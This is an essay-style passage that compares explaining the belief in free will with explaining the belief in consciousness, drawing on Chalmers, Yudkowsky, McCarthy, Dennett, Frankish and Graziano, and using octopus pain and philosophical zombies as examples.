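# Does a causal explanation of consciousness settle which systems are conscious? The comparison with free will

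## The question of which systems are conscious, and three ways to deal with a question

To be conscious is to have experience. Philosophers and scientists who study consciousness want to know how experience relates to the physical world and which things have it. Nearly everyone agrees that an awake adult is conscious and that a rock is not. People disagree about fish, bees, human fetuses and machines, and no instrument can settle the matter because nobody can observe another creature's experience directly.

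One proposal is to set fish and machines aside for now and study people. People believe and say that they are conscious, and these beliefs and statements must have causes. Some philosophers and scientists think that once we know the causes in full, no separate question about who or what is conscious will remain. Their model is free will, where they think the old puzzle disappears once we explain why people feel free. Others think that such an explanation would bring us no closer to knowing whether fish are conscious. Judging between these views requires a few definitions, because "consciousness" and "the problem of consciousness" each have several meanings.

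### What the word covers

"Consciousness" here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A system has it when there is "something it is like" to be that system, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, gives the smell of mothballs as an example. Molecules reach a person's nose, receptors respond, and she can say what is in the wardrobe. The mothballs also smell a certain way to her, and that is an experience.

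Luke Muehlhauser (2017) gives a second example in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. As a teenager, he would sometimes twist an ankle while chasing a basketball and notice nothing until the play ended, perhaps five seconds later, when the pain flooded in. The pain was conscious, but his nervous system's response to the injury during those five seconds probably was not. Muehlhauser leaves open that some process in his brain felt the injury before "he" did.

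People also use "conscious" to mean awake, but wakefulness is different, since a dreamer has experiences while asleep. Self-awareness, a creature's awareness of itself as being aware, is different too, because a creature could presumably be in pain without any such thought. Consciousness is also different from intelligence. A chess program can play very well, and Muehlhauser doubts that there is anything it is like to be one. Some theories tie experience to a brain's monitoring of itself, and some of these things may turn out always to go together in nature, but we would have to discover that, because the definition doesn't guarantee it.

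### Four problems and an octopus

Chalmers divided the subject in 1995 in a way that most later writers have kept. The easy problems are to explain a mind's abilities, such as telling one stimulus from another, bringing information together, directing attention, and reporting on its own states. We explain such an ability by finding the neural or computational mechanism that performs it. Chalmers thought this method was clearly right, but he allowed a century or two for the details, so "easy" is relative. The hard problem is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. Someone who had found the mechanism behind every one of those abilities could still ask why it feels like anything when the mechanism operates.

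The pretty-hard problem is the question of which physical systems are conscious, and in what way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named it in a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He wanted a theory that would agree with common sense in the clear cases and that we could then apply to unclear ones, such as octopuses. Chalmers distinguished several versions of the problem in a comment under the post, and the words "and in what way" come from the version he preferred.

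The last problem is the meta-problem, which Chalmers (2018) defines in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* as the problem of explaining why we think consciousness is hard to explain. People say they cannot see how a brain could produce the taste of coffee. Saying this is behaviour, and behaviour has ordinary causes. The meta-problem is therefore, strictly, one of the easy problems, although it is about the hard problem.

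The octopus shows how much the four differ. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes an experiment in which researchers injected acetic acid into an arm of each octopus. The octopuses groomed the spot and learned to avoid the chamber paired with the injection. When the researchers numbed the arm with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, the octopuses given acid came to prefer the chamber where they had received the lidocaine. Octopuses given saline instead of acid showed no such preference.

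The easy problems here are about how the acid leads the animal to avoid the chamber. They include which receptors the acid sets off, how the signal gets from the arm to the brain, and how the animal stores what it has learned about the chamber. These are questions for neuroscientists, and nothing in principle prevents them from answering them all.

The pretty-hard problem is whether the injury hurt. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* gives criteria from Sneddon and colleagues for answering this. The animal should respond to the injury in its nerves, body and behaviour, show avoidance and protect itself afterwards, and change in what it wants, for example by preferring a place or being willing to take painkillers. Octopuses seem to meet these criteria fairly well. According to the review *Animal sentience*, the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness listed octopuses among the animals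 whose nervous systems are complex enough to support conscious experience. Key and Brown (2018) disagree in *Designing Brains for Pain*. They hold that felt experience in mammals arises in the cerebral cortex, and after reviewing studies of avoidance learning and brain lesions, they conclude that there is no evidence that cephalopods feel pain.

The acid experiment also had no group of octopuses that received the acid and then went through the same sequence with saline instead of lidocaine, so it is hard to be sure that relief from pain explains the preference. A better experiment would include such a group, but it might not end the disagreement, because a mechanism could explain the behaviour on Sneddon's list, and the two sides differ over what we can infer about feeling from such behaviour.

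Suppose that it did hurt. The hard problem is then to explain why those signals felt like something to the octopus, when it seems that the same signals could have produced the grooming and the learning without any feeling.

The meta-problem concerns the people who study the octopus, since octopuses make no remarks about consciousness. It is the problem of explaining why someone who has watched an octopus groom itself and studied its nervous system should still think there is something left to find out. A psychologist could in principle solve it without ever having seen an octopus. This makes the proposal about causal accounts bold, and at first sight odd. Anyone who thinks that an account of why humans talk as they do about experience disposes of the question about the octopus has to explain how it does so.

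### Zombies

Much of the argument about the hard problem relies on the philosophical zombie, an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. It has the same brain in the same state, and it does and says the same things, including complaining about a sore ankle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* notes that some zombies would spend a good deal of time discussing consciousness.

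Few people, if any, think that zombies exist, but philosophers use them to test physicalism, the view that consciousness involves nothing beyond physical processes. Saul Kripke imagined God creating the whole physical universe, down to the last particle, and asked whether God would have to do anything more for there to be consciousness in it. A physicalist has to say no, because on her view the physical facts already fix the facts about experience. But if there could be a world of zombies, physically just like ours but without consciousness, the answer is yes.

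The argument that there could be such a world is short:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. Therefore zombies are possible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject one of them, and much depends on what "conceivable" means. In a loose sense, someone who knows little mathematics can conceive that the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is a fraction of two whole numbers. That is impossible, so being conceivable in this sense doesn't show that something is possible. The argument requires a stricter sense, usually that something is conceivable if nobody can rule it out by reasoning alone.

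Daniel Dennett denies the first premise, that zombies are conceivable. He thinks people who claim to imagine them have not imagined them thoroughly enough. For Dennett, consciousness is a huge collection of capacities for handling information, so a duplicate with all of those capacities would be conscious. Many physicalists accept the first premise and reject the second. They think a conscious state is identical with some physical state, much as water is identical with H2O, and that we can know this only by investigation. On that view, we can imagine one without the other, even though one could never exist without the other.

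Thinking that zombies are possible does not require doubting that our neighbours, or octopuses, are conscious. A philosopher who thinks zombies are possible can also think that the laws of nature give experience to every physical duplicate of a person, so that no zombie could exist in our world. She denies that the physical description alone entails the experience. Aaronson treats the two issues separately. He finds the argument from imagined zombies completely convincing as a reason why no scientific theory will solve the hard problem, but in the same post he writes that he knows of no philosophical reason why the pretty-hard problem should be unsolvable.

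### Answering, reducing and dissolving

One way to deal with a question is simply to answer it. The question of how many hearts an octopus has is well posed, and people answered it by dissecting octopuses and counting three hearts in each.

Sometimes we make progress on a question by finding out what its subject consists of. Physicists discovered that the heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules. In a simple gas such as helium, the mean energy of that motion is (3/2)kT for each molecule, where T is the absolute temperature and k is a constant. This reduction explained why a thermometer rises, and it did not show that heat is unreal. We can still ask which things are hot and how hot they are, and those questions are now easier to answer.

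Chalmers uses the gene to show when a reduction is complete. To be a gene is to store hereditary information and pass it on. Biologists found that DNA does this and worked out how. Someone who accepts this but objects that they haven't explained how DNA comes to be a gene has misunderstood the word "gene".

To dissolve a question is to explain why it arises, thoroughly enough that nothing remains to be answered. The term in this sense comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Dissolving the Question*, which offers free will as an exercise for the reader. Its worked example is whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. Two people can agree that the tree sends vibrations through the air and that nobody has an experience of hearing it, and still argue about the answer. Yudkowsky thinks it is correct to tell them that their argument is meaningless, but not enough, because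 that doesn't explain why two sensible people were arguing.

Yudkowsky's own explanation is roughly that the mind saves effort by using a single category, "sound", for both vibrations and hearing, because they normally occur together. In the empty forest there are vibrations but no hearing, and whether there is a sound still seems to need a yes or no answer, although we already know both facts. Once a person sees how this shortcut produces the feeling of an open question, the feeling is supposed to go away. By his strict standard, a person has not yet dissolved the question if any sense that it is unanswered remains.

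A theorist has to choose between dissolving a problem and solving it. Aaronson thinks it is consistent to hold, with Dennett, that the hard problem can only be dissolved. He objects to claiming both that there is nothing to explain and that one's favourite theory explains it, which he thinks is common in writing about consciousness.

People on all sides return to the example of life. The vitalists doubted that any physical mechanism could do what living things do, such as reproduce and adapt, so they proposed a vital spirit to explain it. In Chalmers's account, the doubts disappeared when biochemists found mechanisms that could do these things. We now associate life with a set of features that Muehlhauser lists as homeostasis (keeping conditions inside the body steady), cellular organisation, metabolism, reproduction and so on. So far, life is a case of reduction, like heat.

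A virus has genes and evolves, but it has no cells or metabolism of its own and can multiply only inside a host's cell. Biologists may disagree about whether to call it alive, but nobody thinks a better microscope would settle the question. We already know which of the usual features of life a virus has, so all that remains is to choose how to use the word "alive".

The example supports less than people sometimes want, because biologists who dissolved the question for viruses did not dissolve it for octopuses, which are alive, or for rocks, which are not. Both sides of the old dispute took life to be a matter of what organisms do. If consciousness is also a matter of what a system does, we should expect "was the octopus in pain?" to become, at least in the awkward cases, a question like the one about the virus. Chalmers denies that consciousness is like this. It does seem natural to object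 that the acid either hurt or did not, and that no decision about the word "pain" would change that.

People disagree about what a complete causal account of our beliefs about our own consciousness would leave unanswered. Some expect it to leave nothing, because once we know why people believe they have experience, the question of which other systems have it will dissolve. Others, including Chalmers, reply that experience is a further fact that an account of beliefs and statements does not explain, so the question remains. Chalmers also argued, in a comment on Aaronson's post, that the question remains whatever one thinks of the hard problem. Even a philosopher who thinks that a state of consciousness simply is a physical state has to find out which physical states those are, and whether an octopus is ever in one.

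## How explaining the belief in free will is meant to remove the puzzle

Most people who chose tea this morning believe that they could have chosen coffee. The choice presumably had causes, and those causes had earlier causes, so it is hard to see how they could have chosen it. Yudkowsky thinks that we can explain the belief completely, and that someone who has followed the explanation will have no questions left about whether people have free will. He made this argument in a series of blog posts in 2008, starting from the argument about the falling tree.

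### The falling tree and the spare unit

His explanation of that argument relied on a single mental category that covers both vibrations and hearing. In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, he outlines how such a category works, using the example of a worker who sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Most of the objects are either blue, egg-shaped, furred, glowing and full of vanadium, or red, cube-shaped, smooth, dark and full of palladium. The factory calls the first kind "bleggs" and the second "rubes".

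Two small neural networks, each with one unit for each of five features, could guess an object's hidden features from its visible ones. The first connects every feature unit to every other, which takes ten connections, while the second connects each feature unit only to an extra central unit, which takes five. With a hundred features, the first would need 4,950 connections and the second 100. The central unit stands for "blegg". A blue egg activates it, and it then activates the units for fur, glow and vanadium.

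About 2% of the blue eggs contain palladium. Suppose the worker picks one up and checks all five features. Every unit in the network without a centre now has a fixed value, but the central unit in the other network could still be on or off. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains are more like the network with the central unit, and that a person experiences the unsettled unit as a question: "But is it really a blegg?" People who know Pluto's orbit, shape and mass can still argue in this way about whether it is a planet.

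Yudkowsky says that the network is a metaphor and that real brains are surely far more complicated. The sketch makes it believable that a brain could produce a question when there is nothing left to find out, but psychologists would have to find out whether our brains do so in this way. The argument also depends on having a complete list of features. If nobody had yet tested the egg for metal, "Is it really a blegg?" would be a sensible way of asking what was inside. With the tree, we have good reason to think the list is complete, since the two people arguing already agree on the facts. The network explains why a question might still seem open after we have answered it, but we need some other reason to think we have answered it.

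### Asking why we believe it

Yudkowsky applies this to free will by replacing "Do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?" The belief is an event in someone's brain, so it has causes whether or not it is true. The method is to trace those causes and see whether the thing believed in is among them, without assuming that the belief is false. A man believes he is wearing socks because light bounces off the socks into his eyes, so the socks are part of the explanation. When a traveller sees a mirage and believes there is a lake ahead, the explanation involves hot air and bent light but no lake.

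We can describe how an eye detects socks. Yudkowsky wants a similar description of what in the brain detects free will from anyone who says he believes in his free will because he has it, just as with the socks. *Dissolving the Question* gives an example of a bad explanation, in which hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and so had more children. Even if that were true, it would tell us why evolution might have favoured the belief, not which mental steps produce it. Yudkowsky also warns that people can think they have finished when all they have is a good refutation. If so, feeling finished is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

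The belief to be explained is that more than one action is open to us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, we assume this when we deliberate, and when we regret a choice we assume that we could have chosen otherwise. Determinism is, roughly, the view that earlier facts and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, including our choices. If it is true, it seems that only one action is open to us each time we choose.

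### A chess program chooses a move

The AI researcher David McAllester compared this with a chess program in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005). Such a program can be fully deterministic, and we know how it works.

Suppose a simple chess program is playing White and has three legal moves. It can take a bishop with its queen, move its rook or push a pawn. It looks ahead only as far as Black's reply.

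The program applies the rules to the position and lists the three moves. At this stage nothing in its memory marks one of them as the move it will play. It then takes each move in turn, works out the board that would result, and goes through Black's replies. If the queen takes the bishop, Black can recapture, and White has lost nine points of material for three, so the program scores the move at −6. The rook move gets 0, and the pawn push, which wins a pawn, gets +1. In general, the score of a move m is

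V(m) = the lowest value of S(m, r) over all of Black's replies r,

where S(m, r) is the value to White of the board after both moves. The program outputs the move with the highest V, so it pushes the pawn.

If we run the program again from the same position, it will push the pawn again, and someone who had already run a copy could have predicted this. But the program examined three moves and played only one, and it rejected the queen move by working out what would follow from it. Its memory did not contain the answer until it had compared the scores.

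Suppose we add a part to the program that reports on its search in English. Halfway through the search, an accurate report would be "I can take the bishop, move the rook or push the pawn, and I have not decided yet." Afterwards it would be "I could have taken the bishop." This second report is true if "could" means that the move was on the list and that the program would have played it if it had scored highest. In that sense, it can be true even if the laws of physics fixed the outcome.

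In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky argues that people have an instinctive planner of this general kind, though his examples are simple planning programs rather than chess. The planner labels some states as reachable. If a woman knows how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco and from there to Berkeley, the planner labels Berkeley as reachable. Her basic actions have the label from the start, because the planner needs somewhere to begin. She cannot observe the labels in her brain, so she notices only that she can go to Berkeley.

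The planner also marks some states as ruled out. For example, a domino on a chequered board always covers one square of each colour, so nobody can cover a board with more squares of one colour than the other. Someone who sees this stops trying. Yudkowsky thinks that when people hear that the world is deterministic, they take it to mean that every action except one is impossible in this way. That seems to contradict their feeling that they can do several things, so free will puzzles them.

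On his account, there is no contradiction in saying that a contented woman at the edge of a cliff could jump if she wanted to, and that it may be physically impossible that she will want to. Whether she will want to depends on her own thinking, so determinism gives her no reason to stop thinking, whereas the argument about colours is a good reason to stop laying dominoes. This is harder to see because "could" has another use. "I could have a heart attack at any time" is about probability, and changing the ending to "at any time I wanted" would give it a quite different meaning.

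I think it counts in favour of this account that any planner has to do something like what Yudkowsky describes.

The explanation also predicts when people should feel free. In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky says that he has this feeling when he believes he can carry out any of several actions, doesn't yet know which he will take, and is still judging their consequences. The feeling should be absent in a jail cell, or when a decision is so forced that he was never uncertain about it. Psychologists could test these predictions, but Yudkowsky bases his argument on the design of planners, not on experiments. He also leaves the hard problem open here, since he doesn't explain why deliberating feels like anything at all.

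### Which systems have free will?

John McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, turned the question of which systems have free will into one about mechanisms. In his sense, a system has free will if it works out the consequences of alternative actions and then does the one whose consequences it prefers. For two actions a1 and a2 in a situation s,

Choose(a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 otherwise.

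Result(a, s) is the situation that the actor expects to follow from taking action a in situation s. McCarthy's example is greedy John, who can end up with $2 million or $1 million and always prefers more money. His preference determines that he will take the $2 million, but to apply it he has to represent getting $1 million, which never happens. McCarthy allowed readers to call this "imitation free will" if their philosophy required it.

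An ordinary chess program has free will in this sense, but a program that looks up a stored move for every position does not, even if it plays the same moves. Ken Thompson built such lookup programs for endgames with five or fewer pieces. So we cannot always tell from a system's behaviour whether it has free will, and may have to look inside it or give it new problems.

McCarthy proposed such a test for apes. An ape pushes a lever left or right, and a prize falls off a shelf and bounces through six baffles to either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If the ape practised on 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it could predict the prize's path. The experimenters would have to ensure that the ape couldn't succeed by a simple rule, such as watching only the last baffle. McCarthy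 suspected that frogs merely react to flies, but he would have changed his mind if a frog that saw two flies turned out to imagine the taste of each before choosing.

A reader of McAllester's argument objected that a thrown rock would have free will too, since it has the "option" of going one way or another. The objection is fair against a definition that mentions only options, but it doesn't apply to McCarthy's. Nothing in the rock represents the path it doesn't take, and it would follow the same path whether a lawn or a greenhouse was in the way, whereas the person throwing it can take the greenhouse as a reason to aim elsewhere.

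Instead of asking only whether a system has free will, we can ask whether it represents alternatives, how far ahead it predicts, whether it changes its choice in response to reasons, and whether it can report on its deliberation. A system may have some of these capacities and lack others, and once we know which it has, there seems to be no extra ingredient to look for. Mark Hadley argues in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* that no conceivable test could distinguish an agent whose choices were undetermined from a complicated automaton. That doesn't prove that human choices are determined, but if he is right, people who insist on an undetermined ingredient cannot find out which creatures have it.

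### Compatibilists, revisionists and sceptics

Philosophers can accept this description of choosing and still disagree about whether people have free will. Compatibilists such as Dennett think we can have it even if determinism is true. J. L. Austin imagined missing a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it, adding that "further experiments" might confirm this. Dennett and Christopher Taylor point out that no experiment would reproduce the original conditions exactly. We would test Austin's claim by having him try many similar putts, and if he holed nearly all of them, we would say he had the ability and missed anyway. Similarly, they argue that whether a chess program could have castled depends on what it does in a range of similar games, which an exact replay would not show.

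Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is meant to show that this is not enough. If determinism is true, our actions follow from the remote past and the laws of nature. We control neither, so it seems that we don't control what follows from them. One version uses the principle that if a person has the power to cause one thing, and that thing guarantees another, she also has the power to cause the other. Suppose a woman kept her hand down but had the power to raise it. Given determinism, her raising it would guarantee that the past or the laws had been different. By the principle, she would have the power to make the past or the laws different, which nobody has.

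Taylor and Dennett reject the principle. On their definition, a person has the power to cause something only if, in similar situations, it would not happen without some action of hers. For example, a woman can bring it about that she waves while it is raining. This guarantees that it is raining, but she has no power to make it rain. *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument* quotes and disputes their reply. An incompatibilist can also object to the definition, because the "similar situations" in which the woman waves must have a slightly different past or different laws, and the two sides disagree about whether such situations have any bearing on what she could have done.

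Some people complain that compatibilists win too easily. One reader of *The Ultimate Source*, who leans towards denying free will, protested that nobody had ever doubted that people have the kind of control Yudkowsky describes. Manuel Vargas, a revisionist, has some sympathy with this complaint. He thinks our ordinary idea of free will includes more than we have reason to believe in, and that we should change the idea but keep the practices of praise and blame that help people respond to moral reasons. Physicists similarly kept the word "atom", which means "uncuttable", after they had split the atom. Yudkowsky is close to this view. He is happy to say he has free will "appropriately defined", but he usually avoids the phrase because other people don't know about his redefinition.

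Sceptics think we lack the free will that matters. Galen Strawson argues that people act as they do because of the way they are, so a person is ultimately responsible for an action only if she is responsible for the way she is. That would require her to have chosen to be that way. But she would have made that choice because of the way she was earlier, and she would have to be responsible for that too, and so on without end. It would not help if determinism were false, since a chance event in her brain is not her doing either. Derk Pereboom also denies that we have the free will needed to deserve blame, though he thinks much of morality would survive without it.

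Yudkowsky agrees that nobody could be the ultimate source of her own choices. A novelist can invent a character's whole nature and past, but she couldn't do the same for herself, even with a time machine, because her own life would already have influenced what she wrote. He thinks people get the idea of an ultimate source by looking at their motives one at a time. Each motive could have been outweighed by the others, so they conclude that something beyond all their motives makes the decision. In his view, the feeling of freedom was never good evidence for such a source, and the source's nonexistence is no reason to call the feeling false.

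### Does anyone deserve blame?

People mostly care about free will because they care about blame. In *Free will*, an early online message, Yudkowsky (1997) argued that people can be blamed for their actions even if determinism is true. He reasoned that you would not have acted without your thoughts, so your thoughts caused the action and there is no moral problem with blaming you. He thought people go wrong when they picture the outcome as already written in a book, with their thoughts forced to match it.

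Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Causality and Moral Responsibility*. Two slightly different versions of a man called John stand in front of a burning orphanage. Both are afraid, and both know how guilty they would feel if they ran. One runs away and the other rescues a toddler. Yudkowsky considers this decision the essence of moral responsibility, even if physics determined it or an alien built John to make it. He thinks that if an alien had created Lenin knowing that Lenin would enslave millions, Lenin would be just as much to blame, and the alien even more so.

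Incompatibilists use similar cases to argue for the opposite conclusion. In Pereboom's best-known example, neuroscientists manipulate a man's brain so that he reasons selfishly and decides to commit a murder. He weighs his options and acts on his own desires, but he doesn't seem to deserve blame. Pereboom then changes the cause of the man's selfishness. In the second version, neuroscientists programme him at the start of his life. In the third, a harsh upbringing makes him selfish, and in the last, ordinary deterministic causes do. If none of these changes affects what he deserves, he doesn't deserve blame in the ordinary case either.

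A compatibilist can reply that one of the changes does matter. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that compatibilists usually distinguish people with a normal history from people who have been manipulated, and that Yudkowsky seemed not to. Compatibilists who make this distinction have to explain why being shaped by a scientist is different from being shaped by a bad childhood. Yudkowsky replies that a man who decides in the ordinary human way is to blame no matter what made him that way, provided that nothing seizes control and overrides his decision. This view is consistent, but many people will find it hard to accept, and knowing how a planner labels its options doesn't help us decide whether they should.

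Michael Moore and Tom Clark agree about the causes of behaviour but disagree about punishment. In *Against Retribution*, Clark says that Moore takes an entirely naturalistic view of human behaviour but still holds that retribution is good in itself. Moore dismisses sympathy for disadvantaged offenders as a "moral hallucination". Clark thinks the sympathy is reasonable because many causes of crime lie outside the offender. A discovery about the offender's brain seems unlikely to settle their disagreement.

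A defender of Yudkowsky's method could say that we should break the question of blame into parts too. One part concerns capacities. Courts have asked whether a defendant could understand the nature and consequences of his acts, and McCarthy points out that this is essentially his own test for free will. Another part concerns what punishment achieves. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that he would tell a condemned man that his act was no doubt inevitable for him, but that the law meant to make it more avoidable by others. Praise may also need separate treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that some philosophers, including Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin, have questioned whether praise requires the same capacities as blame.

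Sceptics can accept all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, most of them deny only that people are responsible in the sense needed to justify resentment, backward-looking blame, retributive punishment and the like. So although the causal account removes a puzzle about what happens when people choose, it leaves open the moral question of whether a wrongdoer deserves to suffer, apart from any good the suffering might do. Explaining why people believe in desert might lead some to give up the belief. But Moore could accept the explanation and keep his view, since a moral belief can have causes and still be correct.

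### What an argument about consciousness would have to copy

Treating consciousness the same way requires explaining how the brain produces the belief in experience, in steps no more mysterious than those of the chess program. The explanation must also not include experience itself among the causes. If experience turned out to be one of the causes of the belief, it would be like the socks, not the lake. The explanation of the belief in free will included the search through options, which is real, but did not need an undetermined choice.

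She also needs an independent reason to think that the description leaves nothing out, because a theory of why consciousness seems mysterious cannot also prove that there is nothing more to find. We could call the question about the palladium egg empty only because the worker had already checked every feature.

The account also has to apply to creatures that lack the belief. A frog has no beliefs about free will, but we can ask whether it compares two flies before choosing one, because the human belief turned out to be about comparing options, which a frog might also do. Similarly, an explanation of why people say they are conscious will help us tell whether octopuses are conscious only if it identifies what people are talking about and how we could look for it in an octopus.

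Explaining a belief removes the puzzle only if any question left over is different from the original one. With free will, the remaining question was about what people deserve. But if we could fully explain why people believe in experience and still wanted to know whether the acid hurt the octopus, the original question would remain.

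## The view that a causal account leaves nothing to ask

In a 2025 essay, Matan Mazor imagines an alien who studies human beings. The alien notices that many of them talk as if their computations had a non-physical side, which they sometimes call consciousness, and doubt that anyone will ever understand it by studying the body. It learns from old documents that many societies once thought only humans were conscious. People now think dogs and apes are conscious, and perhaps birds and squids, but most deny that machines are, including machines that claim to be. Mazor shares these beliefs, and he tries to explain them as the alien would have to, without relying on his own point of view.

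Suppose the alien can trace every such remark back through the speaker's brain. It can predict what people will say about the taste of coffee, and it knows why they find the taste so hard to describe. Some philosophers and scientists think the alien would have missed nothing and could tell us everything there is to know about which creatures are conscious.

### The argument in four steps

Their argument runs as follows:

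1. What people say and believe about their own consciousness has physical causes.
2. A full account of those causes would explain every feature that people report, including that experience seems impossible to put into words and seems not to be physical.
3. We have no evidence for a further property beyond those reports and beliefs.
4. So "is X conscious?" asks only which of those processes X has.

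Almost everyone in this debate accepts the first premise. When a woman says that her ankle hurts, muscles move her tongue, nerves drive those muscles, and other nerves drive those nerves. Someone who believes that a non-physical mind acts on neurons would disagree, but nobody has found a neuron affected in this way.

The second premise is a forecast, since nobody has the full account yet. Dennett tried to make it plausible by examining the features one at a time. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), he considered the idea that the way things look or taste to a person is ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly known to her. He imagined two coffee tasters at Maxwell House, Chase and Sanborn, who have both stopped enjoying the coffee. Chase says it tastes the same as when he joined the firm, but he no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says the coffee now tastes different to him, and he would still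 like the old taste.

Each man is comparing today's coffee with a memory that is years old, although he seems to be describing something that only he can observe. If Chase's memory has drifted along with his sense of taste, the coffee will seem to taste the same to him even though its taste to him has changed, and he cannot check this by tasting more carefully. A scientist might do better by testing his palate and his memory separately. In some cases there may be no answer to whether the taste or the man's reaction to it has changed, because nothing marks the boundary between them. Dennett concluded that nothing has all the features that philosophers had attributed to experience.

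Illusionists disagree with most other people about the third premise. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) presents illusionism as denying the phenomenal properties that philosophers have traditionally thought make an experience conscious, but not as denying consciousness itself. On his view, a man with a twisted ankle is in a real state that makes him limp and want it to stop. The man also has a strong impression of an additional private quality that an account of all this would leave out, but he has no such quality. Most people will reply that their own experience is evidence enough. Illusionists answer with a debunking argument, that this conviction is one of the beliefs the causes already explain.

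Many physicalists want a middle position, on which pain is just as it seems and is also a physical process. Illusionists ask them which process. It can't be pulling one's hand away from a hot pan, because a person can feel the burn and hold still. It doesn't seem to be the thought "I must never do that again" either, because the pain would surely remain if the thought stopped. Whatever process the physicalist proposes, it will seem possible to have it without the pain. She can reply that an identity, like that of water and H2O, doesn't need a further explanation. But chemists can show how H2O molecules account for everything we knew about water, while she believes pain has a feature that no process she can name appears to account for.

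The conclusion requires one more step. If there is no further property, we might decide that nothing is conscious, including both the octopus and the rock. To reach the fourth line, we have to keep the word "conscious" and use it for the processes that produce our talk about consciousness, as physicists kept the word "atom" after learning that atoms could be split. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, takes this step explicitly. He thinks that whether a computation is conscious depends on how we want to define consciousness, and that there is no further fact about it.

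Dennett accepted the whole argument, and Frankish accepts at least the first three lines. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano also accepts those three lines and names the process he thinks the question is about. Yudkowsky accepts the first premise and something close to the conclusion, but reaches it by different reasoning.

### The zombie who writes philosophy

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued against zombies by asking what they would write. In a zombie world, every atom moves as it does here, so Chalmers's twin publishes the same books about consciousness, and the same causes produce them. So if zombies are possible in the way the argument requires, experience is not among the causes of the books. The same is true of the silent thought "I am aware of my own thinking", because a person can say that thought aloud, and the thought then causes her lips to move.

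Chalmers's zombie twin reasons exactly as he does and concludes, falsely, that it has experience. Chalmers would therefore believe that he has experience whether or not he did, so his belief is true only by luck. Yudkowsky finds this incredible and thinks it far more likely that whatever makes us talk about consciousness is consciousness.

Chalmers replied in a comment that this was an argument against a different view, epiphenomenalism, which holds that experience has no effects. He thinks zombies are possible but does not endorse epiphenomenalism. Experience might act on the brain, in which case something else would have to produce the same effects in the zombie world. Or experience might be the inner nature of matter, which physics describes only by what it does. The zombie world would then obey the same equations, but its matter would have a different inner nature.

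This reply is fair, because the possibility of zombies doesn't by itself imply that experience does nothing. But it doesn't entirely remove Yudkowsky's worry. If experience is the inner nature of matter, someone who knew only the equations could still predict every word of the books, and her prediction would be the same whether that inner nature was experience or something else.

Yudkowsky drew a general principle from the argument. If a change doesn't affect whatever causes a person to talk about consciousness, we should not expect it to remove her consciousness. Replacing each of her neurons with a device that responds to signals in the same way would be such a change. He also considered an enormous table that lists what a person would say in reply to any remark, rather like Thompson's stored chess moves. The table gives the answer "yes" when asked whether it is conscious, but it doesn't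 follow that it is, because somebody had to fill it in. Yudkowsky would trace the answer back to whatever worked out what the person would say, and look for the consciousness there.

But he is not an illusionist, because he thinks that people who talk about consciousness are talking about something, though he did not claim to have found out what it is. So he sees the octopus question as a factual one, which stays open until someone identifies what causes people to talk about consciousness and looks for that cause in an octopus.

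### Graziano and the squirrel

Graziano tells a story about a psychiatric patient who was sure he had a squirrel in his head. A doctor who wanted to explain this would ask how the man's brain came to contain the information that there was a squirrel, and why he could not help trusting it, rather than how neurons could produce a squirrel. Graziano thinks scientists should treat the claim to have inner experience the same way.

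Graziano's attention schema theory starts with attention, which he understands as a mechanical process. Signals in the brain compete, and the brain strengthens some at the expense of others. The strengthened signals have more influence on what the person does and remembers. Anything that has to control a complicated process does better with a model of it. To control an arm, the brain uses a rough, constantly updated model of the arm's position and movement, known as the body schema. This model leaves out the tendons, because knowing about them would not help anyone reach for a cup. It can also be badly wrong, as when someone who has lost an arm still feels it. Graziano proposes that the brain also has a rough model of its own attention, the attention schema.

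He explains what the model would do by building up a machine in stages. At first the machine has only a model of an apple in front of it. If we ask what is there, it can answer "a red, round apple", but if we ask whether it is aware of the apple, it has no information to answer with. We then add a model of the machine itself, covering its body and where it stands. It can now describe both the apple and itself, but it still has no information about the relation between them, even though its circuits are attending to the apple.

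Finally, we add a model of the machine's attention. A useful model would leave out the circuits and competing signals. It would represent attention as something inside the machine that can take hold of an apple or a thought and make it available for action and memory. The machine can now tell us that it has a mental hold on the apple. If we ask what the hold is made of, it finds no weight or material in the model, so it answers that the hold is somewhere inside it but isn't physical. If we suggest that it is only consulting a model, it will disagree, because the model doesn't include the information that it is a model.

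On this theory, the model has so little detail that people say experience is hard to describe, and it omits the mechanism, so they say experience isn't physical. Graziano compares this with how we see white light. White light is a mixture of colours, but the visual system uses a simplified code, so we see it as brightness without colour.

The theory also explains why we see minds in other things. Graziano thinks the brain uses the same kind of model to keep track of what other people are attending to, and that this model is easily triggered. People watching a ventriloquist know the puppet is made of wood but still have the impression that it is aware of them.

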